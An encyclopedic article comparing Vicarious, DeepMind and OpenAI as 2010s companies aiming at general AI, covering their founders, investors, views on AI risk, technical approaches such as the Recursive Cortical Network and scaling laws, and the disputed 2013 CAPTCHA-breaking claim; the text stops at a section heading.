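# Vicarious, DeepMind and OpenAI: three companies of the 2010s founded to build general AI

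## Three companies with one goal, and the investors they shared

Vicarious, DeepMind and OpenAI set out in the 2010s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London the same year, and a group that included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Vicarious based its designs on how the brain is organised. The other two relied on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units by adjusting the connections between them to reduce errors on large amounts of data. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT. Vicarious had lost most of its prominence by the time Alphabet,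 Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

The three companies wanted to build general AI, whereas most of what people call AI is narrow. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI, because it could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but do almost nothing else. Early AI researchers hoped to build general intelligence, but it proved so difficult that most researchers turned to narrower problems with more immediate uses.

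A company that named AGI as its aim in 2010 was therefore unusual, though it had predecessors. Doug Lenat had been building Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge with software to reason over it, since 1984. Numenta, the company George left to start Vicarious, was already looking for general intelligence in how the brain works. Even in 2017 the field was small. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects worldwide. The 2020 survey searched more widely and raised the figure for 2017 to 70, but many of those were university groups or very small companies.

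Phoenix defined AGI more strictly than usual. In an interview with High (2016), *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, he described it as a program that, given the same sensory experience a person has between birth and adulthood, learns the same concepts and abilities. This definition limits the data a system can use. A system that matched people at everything, but only after reading far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, would be AGI in the ordinary sense but not in Phoenix's. DeepMind and OpenAI set themselves no such limit, so the three companies shared a goal only in the looser sense.

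### Founders, legal forms and missions

George had co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky while finishing a PhD at Stanford, and was its chief technology officer. Phoenix, called Scott Brown in 2011 coverage, had run Frogmetrics, a touchscreen analytics start-up. He had also been entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where Peter Thiel is a partner. FinSMEs' *Vicarious Raises $15M in Series A Financing* (2012) dates Vicarious's founding to February 2010. Good Ventures' press release on the same financing (2012) also dates the founding to 2010, but the launch to February 2011.

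The company's full name was Vicarious FPC Inc. FPC stands for "flexible purpose corporation", a legal form that California introduced in 2012. Such a company can pay its shareholders, but its directors may weigh a stated social purpose against profit. Phoenix told High that Vicarious had put social good ahead of investors' returns. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* described Vicarious as not registered as a for-profit. That is an overstatement, since its backers bought shares and stood to gain if the company succeeded.

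In 2014 Vicarious's website gave the company's aim as "human-level intelligence in vision, language, and motor control". BGR's *Elon Musk* quoted this when little else about the company was public. Vicarious kept its aim through a large change in its business. In a post introducing its robots for factories and warehouses, Vicarious (2020) still said it was founded "to build the first artificial general intelligence".

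DeepMind was an ordinary private company until Google bought it. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote its researchers describing their aim as systems that "learn to solve any complex problem without needing to be taught how".

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its founding mission was to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need to make money for anyone. By 2017 its founders could see that they needed more money than they had, Musk's lawyer said in court in 2026. In 2019, about four years after it was founded, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, owned by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn a return up to a limit.

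### Who put in what

Founders Fund, where Phoenix had worked, led the first institutional round for Vicarious, as The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012) reported. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Adam D'Angelo, Facebook's former chief technology officer and a co-founder of Quora, also took part. In August 2012 Vicarious raised another $15 million. Good Ventures, an investment firm founded by Moskovitz that promised all its earnings to a charitable foundation, led the round, and Moskovitz joined the board.

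The $40 million round that made Vicarious famous came in March 2014. Phoenix confirmed to Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming* that the venture firm Formation8, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested, but would not comment on reports that Musk had too. Musk confirmed on television three months later that he had invested. Jeff Bezos, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce added an undisclosed amount that spring. The total had reached $70 million by January 2015, according to *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015). The industrial companies Samsung, Wipro and ABB also invested.

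In 2017 Khosla Ventures led a further $50 million round. Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017) put the total raised at $122 million, and the data firm PitchBook put it at $138 million. Vicarious gave its own figure as over $150 million in March 2020, and by the time of its sale it claimed over $250 million on its website. If those figures are right, well over half of the money arrived in 2017 or later, when the company was pitching AI for robots, and about $100 million came in the last two years or so before the sale. The famous investors of 2014 paid for a fairly small part of what Vicarious spent.

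OpenAI's best-known funding figure is the $1 billion that Fitzgerald and colleagues write its founding investors "pledged", which may not be how much they gave. The only payment schedule to come out at the 2026 trial had Musk giving $5 million a quarter until he stopped. At $20 million a year, that was still more than Vicarious raised in its whole 2012 round. Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 was an investment, separate from the pledge.

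| Backer | Company | When | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | DeepMind | Before January 2014 | Equity |
| Elon Musk | Vicarious | 2014 | Equity, reportedly in the $40 million round |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | From 2015 | Co-founder; donations, at one time $5 million a quarter |
| Founders Fund | Vicarious | By 2011, and 2012 | Equity; led the first institutional round |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Vicarious | By 2011, and 2012 | Equity; led the $15 million round through Good Ventures; board seat |
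| Adam D'Angelo | Vicarious | By 2011 | Equity |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Vicarious | 2014 | Equity, in the $40 million round |
| Jeff Bezos | Vicarious | 2014 | Equity, amount undisclosed |
| Khosla Ventures | Vicarious | 2017 | Equity; led the $50 million round; board seat |
| Founding backers, jointly | OpenAI | 2015 | Pledge of $1 billion |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 | Investment of $1 billion |

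Musk put money into all three companies and has spoken publicly about his reasons each time, which makes his the clearest case of overlap. Accounts of the period often connect other Vicarious backers, including Thiel and D'Angelo, with DeepMind or OpenAI. Moskovitz, D'Angelo and Zuckerberg had worked together at Facebook, and Thiel was an early investor there. People in this small and very rich circle heard about the same few start-ups. Their backing of Vicarious shows that they found its founders credible and its goal worth funding, but it is weak evidence that any of them had compared its technical approach with DeepMind's and judged it equally good.

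### What the backers wanted

Musk explained his stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious in a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reports him as saying that he wanted to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could have a dangerous outcome, and was not "trying to make any investment return". He also brought up the *Terminator* films. When the interviewers asked what anyone could do about the danger, Musk said he didn't know.

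Some people who already worried about AI risk objected that an investment funds whatever the company does, regardless of the investor's intentions. They thought DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research and no safety engineering, so investing in it meant funding unsafe AI. It was also unclear how owning shares would help Musk to watch anything. The best reply anyone offered was that a company may tell its investors things it tells nobody else, and that a rich man who took the danger seriously might go on to fund work against it.

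Both sides of that exchange hold up fairly well. Musk's minority stake gave him no lasting influence over DeepMind, which Google already owned when he gave the interview, but he did go on to fund OpenAI. When he testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, he traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation with Larry Page of Google, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about the survival of humans than of AI. He told the court that Google had the money, the computers and the talent at that time, and that "there was no counterbalance." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had wanted a for-profit company in which he owned more than half, had tried to merge OpenAI with Tesla, and cared most about winning the race with Google.

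Both men were arguing a case, and Musk was describing his own motives eleven years later. Both said Google was the rival, but they differed on whether Musk wanted to restrain the race or win it. According to evidence from the same trial, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Zuckerberg. Yet Zuckerberg had earlier invested in Vicarious, in the same year as Musk.

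The other backers gave more conventional reasons. Moskovitz said that even the technologies Vicarious developed along the way would be "immensely impactful". Cari Tuna, who ran the Good Ventures foundation, thought it essential that "the right people" bring AI into the world, which is close to a safety argument but depends entirely on the founders' character. By 2017 the tone had changed, and the later investors' reasons did not depend on AGI being near. In Vicarious's announcement of the Khosla round, Vinod Khosla talked about robots that had been physically capable for a decade and lacked only good software. Samsung and ABB hoped for components they could use in their own products.

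### What the companies said about risk

OpenAI made safety part of its founding purpose and said on its website that it would try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI". DeepMind described safety and ethics as its highest priority. Its researchers worked with OpenAI's on long-term safety, including a project on training AI systems from human preferences. *Slides online from The Future of AI* lists all three DeepMind founders and Musk as guests at a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers and specialists in economics, law and ethics discussed how to avoid the technology's pitfalls.

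Vicarious treated AI safety as less urgent. Phoenix told ZDNet that every new technology brings real risks and needs testing, and that AI might at some point need more attention to safety, "but the research is at a really early stage now." This view was consistent with his timetable, since the same article put the company's first full product as late as 2031.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed AGI projects in 2017 and 2020. In the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues put all three companies in the same cluster, of corporate projects that state humanitarian goals and engage with safety. They listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest AGI projects they found, and rated Vicarious "medium-large". They rated all three companies "active" on safety; Vicarious had been rated "moderate" in 2017.

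That step up should not count for much. For DeepMind and OpenAI, the entries rest partly on joint research into the long-term safety of AI. For Vicarious, they rest on its website, where the company promised "high standards of industrial safety" and said it would deal with safety issues as it developed products. Any company that puts robot arms next to factory workers has to do that, and it has little to do with whether an AGI would remain under human control. The surveys acknowledge the difficulty of relying only on public statements. Hardly any of the corporate projects listed profit as a goal, for example, though many presumably had it.

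George did have a considered view on the largest of these risks, the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and ability runs away from human control. In his slides for a talk, George, in *Working towards human-level intelligence*, argues that such growth would limit itself because a mind needs data as well as cleverness. One part of the argument uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, Y the data a system has gathered about it, and Z anything the system computes from Y alone. Then

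I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Going over the same data again cannot add information about the world that the data did not hold. The other part concerns time. George imagines a superhuman AI that someone built before anyone understood gravity, and asks how long it would take to discover that the Earth needs 365 days to go round the Sun. The world produces some data at its own pace, and a faster thinker still has to wait for it.

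The theorem is correct, but it sets an upper limit and doesn't show that any particular system is close to it. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. The information was there, but it needed someone who could extract it. An AI that was better than people at extracting information might learn a lot from existing records before exhausting them. The point about time is stronger, at least for knowledge that depends on slow processes.

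In the same slides, George gave a better than even chance of solving the fundamental research problems of AGI within ten to twenty years. He was still relaxed because, as he put it in a much later interview, he thought AI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems as they came up and adapt.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with George despite sharing many of his views. Byrnes also expects AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and thinks highly of George's work. But he argues that growth can be very fast without being infinitely fast. An AI could read or practise in simulation at ten or a hundred times human speed. Where it has to deal with the real world in real time, ten copies could talk to ten people for an hour and then pool what they had learned. Byrnes guesses that training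 such a system to adult competence would take months. He also argues that gradual progress wouldn't necessarily give much warning, because new algorithms attract almost no attention while they work badly, and the gap between the first impressive results and real danger might be a couple of years or less.

Byrnes concludes that researchers should work out how to give such a system safe motives before they work out the rest of the algorithm. That problem could take a long time to solve, even with plenty of trial and error. Byrnes thinks human drives come mainly from parts of the brain other than the cortex, so studying the cortex will not solve it.

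Byrnes offers these numbers as guesses, but they show where the disagreement lies. George's argument, if it works, rules out unlimited growth. His conclusion that people will have time to adapt also requires the limit to keep growth slow compared with how long governments and researchers take to respond, and his own example allows the AI a year.

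## What each company thought intelligence required

On 4 January 2015, George and Hassabis spoke in a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" at the Puerto Rico meeting on the future of AI. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) also shows Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director that December. The three had much the same goal, but their companies came to have quite different ideas about the obstacles to it.

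### George's old brain and new brain

George defined intelligence as the ability to model the world and act on it. Animals can also act without much of a model. On his account, the older parts of the brain mostly link a stimulus to a response, and this worked very well for a very long time, including for dinosaurs with brains the size of walnuts.

George complained that many modern AI methods still worked like the old brain. Engineers tune an adjustable function from stimulus to response on a very large number of examples. They use evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or back-propagation, which works backwards through a network to find how much each connection contributed to an error. George compared the result to a look-up table and considered it a black box with little capacity for imagination or planning, however well it performed. DeepMind's two main tools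 at the time were back-propagation and reinforcement learning.

Comparing a trained network to a look-up table is an exaggeration, since the network also gives sensible answers to inputs that fall between its examples. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) made a more careful comparison in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, likening each deep-learning network to an animal that evolution has fitted to one niche, such as a frog that catches flies. The network does well inside its niche but badly just outside it, for example when someone slightly alters a video game it has mastered.

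Mammals also have a neocortex, which has much the same layered structure throughout yet handles sight, hearing and touch. George inferred that a single set of assumptions about the world must work for all of these senses. He called this the "magic middle" of learning architectures, general enough for many kinds of problem but specific enough to learn from few examples.

A learner needs assumptions because of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm that learns quickly on some problems therefore does so because its assumptions suit them, and it does worse on others. George's favourite example was that people recognise a cat at a glance but are very bad at telling QR codes apart, presumably because human vision expects smooth surfaces and continuous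 edges.

To find the right assumptions, Vicarious looked for features of the brain that matched some regularity in the world and made a computation easier, rather than trying to copy the brain cell by cell. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dileep George criticised the Blue Brain project, which simulated neurons in biological detail. He compared it to wiring up accurate models of transistors without knowing how a microprocessor works. He had also disagreed with Hawkins at Numenta about learning rules, because he didn't want to reject a rule merely for seeming biologically implausible given current knowledge.

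In the 2015 talk, George gave better than even odds of solving the fundamental research problems in ten to twenty years, or between 2025 and 2035. He saw only a small possibility of solving them in five to ten years, and for five years or less his answer was "No way". His list of open questions included scene understanding, concept learning, language, and joining perception to movement. The slides include no test for when any of these would count as solved, so the forecast will be hard to score even in 2035.

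### How the Recursive Cortical Network reads a letter

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) was Vicarious's main attempt to build a working system from this argument. The company described it in a 2017 *Science* paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Computer Vision News (2018) remarked that the paper went against the prevailing trend because it used no deep learning and built entirely on methods from before 2006.

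RCN is a generative model. It represents how objects give rise to images, so it can generate images as well as recognise the objects in them. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact account of its parts.

Outlines come from a hierarchy that alternates layers of features with layers of pools. A feature is a variable that is either on or off, such as "there is a corner here". A pool selects among slightly different versions of a feature, such as the same line segment moved a little to the left or right. Features higher up combine the selections of several pools below. In one example, four line segments make a corner and four corners make a square. Letters that share a part can share the nodes for it.

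A convolutional network, the standard deep-learning design for images, also alternates feature detection with pooling. With pooling alone, each pool selects independently, so one piece of an edge can shift left while its neighbour shifts right, making the outline jagged. RCN adds lateral connections between neighbouring pools to rule out combinations that would break the contour. It keeps separate copies of these connections for different higher-level features, because the curve that suits an "o" would be wrong for an "n".

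RCN represents surfaces separately from shape, using a grid of variables for the appearance of each patch. Neighbouring patches should look alike unless a contour runs between them. Keeping shape apart from appearance should let the system recognise a chair made of ice, or a banana in rainbow colours, without having seen one before. Training sets the features, the lateral connections and the surface parameters without back-propagation.

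Reading an image means finding the set of letters and parts that best explains it. If h is one such explanation, RCN looks for the h with the highest probability given the image, and by Bayes' rule

P(h | image) ∝ P(image | h) × P(h).

The first factor measures how well the explanation accounts for the ink, and the second how plausible it was beforehand.

George used the example of an "r" standing so close to an "n" that the two look like an "m". The ink might have three upright stems, two arches joining them, and a small spur at the top of the middle stem, where the "n" begins. The first pass, upwards, treats each stroke as evidence for every letter that could have produced it, so "r", "n" and "m" all look likely. The downward pass then tests these letters by working out which strokes each would produce. An "m" would produce everything except the spur, but an "r" next to an "n" would produce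 the spur as well.

Suppose each letter in an explanation divides its probability by 10, and each unexplained stroke divides it by 1,000. The "m" leaves the spur unexplained, so it scores 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1/10,000. The "rn" scores 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100, which makes it 100 times as likely. Without the spur, "m" would score 1/10 and be 10 times as likely as "rn", because one letter is a simpler explanation than two.

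As "r" and "n" gain support, less evidence reaches "m", an effect known as explaining away. George gives the example of a burglar alarm. Someone who hears it go off suspects a burglar, but much less so after hearing on the radio of an earthquake nearby.

In RCN, neighbouring nodes exchange messages about how likely each one is to be on, instead of adding up scores for whole words in this way. The messages go up, down and sideways until the network settles. No theorem guarantees that a network with as many loops as RCN will settle on the best answer, or even a good one. Vicarious made it work partly by choosing the order of the messages, guided by the timing of activity in the visual cortex.

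George accepted that a deep network could also learn to read "rn", but said it would need training on a great many crowded pairs, whereas RCN could work out a new combination when it met one. Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) calls the built-in structure "scaffolding" and contrasts it with learning from a blank slate. The company also wanted one model to answer many questions, such as where an object ends or what lies behind it, without retraining for each. George and his colleagues admitted that such a model might at first perform worse than systems built for a single task, but they expected it to overtake them in the longer term because it needed less data and generalised better.

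### DeepMind's deep networks and borrowed ideas

DeepMind's best-known early system, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned to play video games for the Atari 2600 console. The company first described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and a 2015 paper in *Nature* made it famous. DQN received the screen's pixels and the score, and chose joystick movements.

It did this by learning a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a when the screen shows s. Suppose that the action brings an immediate reward r and a new screen s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards

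r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each estimate thus learns from the one that follows it, and news of a reward gradually works its way back to the moves that led to it.

Nothing in this describes paddles, balls or walls. But DQN did have some structure built in, because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture. The idea for such detectors goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex around 1960. George's objection to convolutional networks was that neuroscientists had learned a lot since then and AI researchers had made little use of it.

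The training procedure also borrowed from neuroscience. Successive screens in a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. DQN therefore stored its experiences and learned from them later in shuffled order. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, connect this to cells in a rat's brain that fire in sequence as the rat runs a maze and repeat the sequence while it rests. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in the review *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call the store of experiences "a very primitive hippocampus", after the part of the brain that records single events.

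Hassabis had trained as a neuroscientist, and much of the review matches Vicarious's views. It starts from the premise that the space of possible designs for general AI is vast, that few of them would work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any do. It also rejects Blue Brain's approach of copying neural circuits in detail. But it treats biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and adds that only what works ultimately matters to an engineer. Neuroscience could suggest new algorithms, or show that an existing one was worth more effort if the brain turned out to use something similar.

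The review even makes George's main criticism of DQN, describing the system as mostly reactive, mapping what it perceives to an action without planning ahead. This takes little computation, but it needs a lot of experience and adapts poorly when the value of an outcome changes. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although DeepMind used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, a network trained on one game could not play another well. Vicarious criticized deep learning as a whole for the same narrowness.

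DeepMind tried to remedy deep learning's weaknesses by adding other mechanisms to it. The review describes a memory that lets a system repeat an action that worked once, without waiting for slow training. Another technique protects the connections that matter for an old task while the network learns a new one. For Go, DeepMind combined deep networks with a search through possible future moves. Hassabis and his colleagues took most of these mechanisms, or at least the inspiration for them, from psychology and neuroscience. They let the networks learn most of their representations through training, whereas Vicarious had specified much of what its system would represent in advance.

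### OpenAI's turn to scale

OpenAI began with less of a theory of intelligence than Vicarious or DeepMind. Its launch statement, OpenAI (2015), says researchers once expected that solving chess and similar tasks would lead them to the algorithms of human-level intelligence, but the solutions proved much less general than hoped. Deep learning had done better, it says, because engineers could design "architectures that can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" according to the data, instead of writing a new algorithm by hand for each problem. OpenAI expected people to keep gradually reducing the limits of such systems, but the statement does not specify what they still lack or say when human-level AI will arrive.

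OpenAI's early work was similarly varied. In 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning that included the Atari games. *Back to Basics* (2018) is one of the outside studies that used Gym. OpenAI also trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube and built the GPT series of language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI a reason to concentrate on that last line of work. They trained many language models, ranging from 768 adjustable parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. With enough data, they found that

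L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is about 0.95. So a model with twice as many parameters should have a loss about 5 per cent lower, and the same should hold for the next doubling.

Five per cent is not much, and halving the loss this way would take a model about 9,000 times as large. The result was valuable because it was regular. A company could train small models cheaply, extend the trend in their results, and estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. The loss followed similar laws as data and computing power increased. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

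Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power for larger models and much less for more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of GPT-3 to this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, making it over a hundred times larger than any model in their study.

The scaling law predicts average loss, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually. Their finding that a model's shape mattered little came mostly from varying the proportions of a single design, the Transformer, so it doesn't show that a different design could not do better.

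### Structure, data and computing power

Before training, Vicarious built into its models the assumptions that a picture contains objects in front of a background and that objects have outlines and surfaces. DeepMind assumed less about what the world contains and built in more general-purpose machinery, such as memory. By 2020 OpenAI was relying on a standard architecture and a great deal of text.

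The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs some assumptions, but not how many it needs in the real world or whether an engineer should supply them, so it doesn't settle which company was right. George and colleagues note that a convolutional network can learn to classify QR codes, and even patterns of pure noise. They take this as a sign that it lacks human-like assumptions, but someone who wanted a general learner might count it as an advantage.

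Building structure into a model also takes effort. George argued that RCN's assumptions follow from the smoothness of natural signals, which would cover speech and video as well as still images. But those assumptions have no obvious counterpart in written language. Vicarious built other systems for the dynamics of objects and for learning concepts, and in 2020 it was only starting to connect these to language, in very simple worlds. George and his co-authors conceded that learning complex models of RCN's type was still a significant challenge. OpenAI could improve its models without solving a problem like that each time.

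The companies also measured progress differently. George wanted training sets far smaller than test sets, the reverse of normal practice. He told the Puerto Rico meeting that Vicarious had solved CAPTCHAs with fewer than 1,000 training examples. Kaplan and colleagues used a text collection of about 16 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need over 120 years to finish it, far more than Phoenix's definition of AGI allowed.

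Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so scaling improves data efficiency somewhat, though the models needed a very large number of examples to begin with. Which measure matters more depends largely on the job. A factory robot that meets a new part has few examples to learn from, so efficiency matters a lot. For written language, an enormous number of examples already exists, and a company that can afford the computers has little reason to use fewer.

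The companies disagreed most sharply over whether more computing power would make new principles unnecessary. In 2017, DeepMind's researchers credited faster computers with some of the recent progress, but still expected ideas from neuroscience to become indispensable. Shortly after GPT-3's release, Vicarious co-founder Dileep George said he found it intriguing and expected its successors to look more impressive, but that "just scaling it up is not going to give us AGI".

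His main reason was that text leaves out most of what people know. Nobody writes down that walking forwards is easier than walking backwards. Someone who hears that Sally hammered a nail into the floor knows the nail is vertical by picturing the scene, and George thought the knowledge needed to picture it comes from seeing and moving. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that a system forced to compress enough text might have to discover something like those concepts. George said this was impossible because the information was not in the text.

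That was too strong. A fact that nobody states can still leave traces in what people write, and chatbots in 2026 routinely answer questions like the one about the nail. But many of them also learn from images and by reinforcement, so their success is weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone. George also thought AGI would need feedback connections, a memory for single events, and the ability to work out what would happen if it intervened in the world, and he did not think Transformers could provide these. He allowed that researchers might build many such structures into neural networks, and said this had already begun.

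## The CAPTCHA claim: coverage, criticism and tests

Vicarious made its first public claim for the Recursive Cortical Network on 28 October 2013. The claim was about CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type, on the theory that people can read them and programs can't. Google's version, reCAPTCHA, was the most widely used. In a press release, Vicarious (2013) announced success rates "up to 90%" on modern CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. The company released a video with the announcement, but no paper or code.

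The release also cited a rule of thumb that a CAPTCHA scheme is broken once a program can solve 1 per cent of its puzzles. The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013) attributes the rule to researchers at Stanford. The threshold makes sense for security, because a spammer's program can try a hundred times, but it is a very low standard for reading. Phoenix instead emphasised efficiency. He said that IBM's Watson and deep neural networks relied on "brute force", whereas Vicarious needed very little data or computing power. He told Popular Science that ten examples of each letter were enough.

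The 90 per cent figure was ambiguous. Vicarious's chart showed average accuracy per character, but a website visitor has to get every character right. If a program reads each character correctly 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a seven-character string right only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9^7). George later said he meant the pass rate for whole CAPTCHAs.

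Phoenix told Reuters, in a story that Euro Weekly News (2013) carried, that the company had no plans to sell the program. He said it wanted to show a first step towards a brain-like machine and that it was the best place in the world to do AI research. The second aim sounds partly like an appeal to recruits. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, George said they hadn't published a paper because publishing was "very constraining" and made researchers think only a year ahead. Phoenix added that they didn't want to give spammers ideas.

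### LeCun's objections and George's replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks then at New York University, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He made four numbered objections, and George answered each. *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013), a thread on the mailing list for Numenta's software, preserves the exchange.

LeCun thought the task uninteresting. He argued that only spammers and security researchers wanted to break CAPTCHAs, so few vision researchers had tried and records would be easy to beat. George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that generally make vision hard, and he promised results on standard benchmarks later. I think both points are right within limits, because separating touching letters is a real vision problem, but a high score means less when few people have competed for it.

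Vicarious published benchmark results four years later, including results on handwritten digits and text in photographs. The accompanying list of datasets does not include ImageNet, the photo-recognition contest that LeCun had named as a proper test.

LeCun also pointed out that it is easy to succeed on a dataset "you cooked up yourself". George replied that the program had passed 90 per cent of 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from Google's own service on 5 November, and he posted a link to them. This dealt with the worry about where the images came from, but he was writing in October 2013, so they were at least eleven months old. He also called them a "validation set", which usually means data that developers consult while tuning a system, and systems tend to score higher on such data than on new images. Nobody outside the company could run the program on fresh images.

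LeCun considered object recognition a much harder problem, and noted that Google and Baidu had already deployed deep-learning systems for it. George said, without giving figures, that Vicarious's system also recognised objects and that CAPTCHAs were just one demonstration.

LeCun's last objection was that programs had long been able to separate and recognise characters at the same time, and he linked to a demonstration of a 20-year-old system. George replied that the letters in that video were already well separated, and asked to see any current system parse modern CAPTCHAs. The challenge was reasonable, but by 2014 other programs were recognising distorted text with over 99 per cent accuracy.

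George ended by asking whether LeCun had reacted the same way to Watson, which had won a television quiz show. He thought it was good to occasionally post results that ordinary people could connect with. Facebook hired LeCun to run its AI research that December, but Zuckerberg still invested his own money in Vicarious within months.

On the Numenta mailing list, one subscriber took the episode as a warning that brain-inspired projects needed replicable results on problems the field already accepted. Jeff, almost certainly Jeff Hawkins, whose company George had left, preferred to "under-promise and over-deliver". He thought there was only one way to build intelligent machines, so he saw no need to hurry.

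### Other sceptics

Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had heard as many as 50 claims in ten years that it had been beaten, and Scientific American counted Vicarious's as the 51st. He told the BBC that the results were difficult to verify, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Artificial intelligence firm claims to have cracked CAPTCHAs* (2013). But he said that many AI researchers worked on perception, and that computer vision would be useful even if it didn't lead to AI. Nils Nilsson, who had taught George at Stanford, thought the work was probably "a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more. Critics quoted by Gizmodo said the program failed when the letters were on a checkerboard background or came from a non-Roman alphabet.

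Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* used LeCun's word "textbook" for the opposite fault, calling the announcement "a textbook example of managed expectations". It also called it a stunt and complained that Vicarious had chosen a task fit for a schoolchild, then put off everything more exciting. The press release partly supports both criticisms. In it, Moskovitz says the company is building "the first truly intelligent machines", while the company says that commercial uses are many years away.

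### The results of 2017

*Science* published Vicarious's paper in October 2017, four years after the announcement. According to the company's summary, a single model solved 66.6 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) reported that people solved 87.4 per cent of the same reCAPTCHAs. Only a model tuned to one particular style could reach 90 per cent, the figure Vicarious had announced in 2013.

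Vicarious put more emphasis on how little data RCN had needed. It claimed that RCN was 300 times as data-efficient as its deep-learning rivals on a benchmark of text in photographs. Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA* gave a figure of around 5,000 times fewer training images. These ratios compare how much data each system used, which may be very different from how much it needed. Engineers with millions of images normally train on all of them, so the result doesn't show how well the same kind of network would do with a few hundred.

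The company also ran a test in which it moved the letters in a CAPTCHA slightly further apart. A convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs got much worse, but RCN did not. Vicarious made these test images itself, so LeCun's worry about home-made data applies here more than it did in 2013. But other researchers found a similar weakness. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks that broke artificial CAPTCHAs quickly and accurately but were brittle. Improving the program that generated the training images made the networks more robust, which suggests that the brittleness came at least partly from the data.

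WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) called CAPTCHAs a key benchmark for AI researchers, though LeCun had earlier denied that they were. By then, Google had spent five years moving reCAPTCHA from distorted text to pictures.

### A convolutional network on the same images

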